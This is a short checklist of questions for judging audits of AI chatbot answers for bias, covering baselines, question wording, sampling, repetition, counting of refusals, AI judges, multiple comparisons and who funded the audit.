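- What did the auditors compare the answers with, and would a different baseline reverse the verdict?
- Do people really ask these questions, and did the auditors include wordings from both sides?
- Did the answers come from the product that people use or from the developer interface, and on what dates?
- How many different questions are there, as opposed to answers?
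- Did the auditors repeat each question, so that they could separate a lean from chance?
- How did they count refusals and missing summaries?
- If an AI judge rated the answers, how many did people check, and did the judge make the same errors on both sides?
- How many comparisons did the auditors run, and did they report the ones that found nothing?
- If the audit makes claims about readers' beliefs, did anyone test readers?
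- Who paid for the audit, and can others see the questions and answers?
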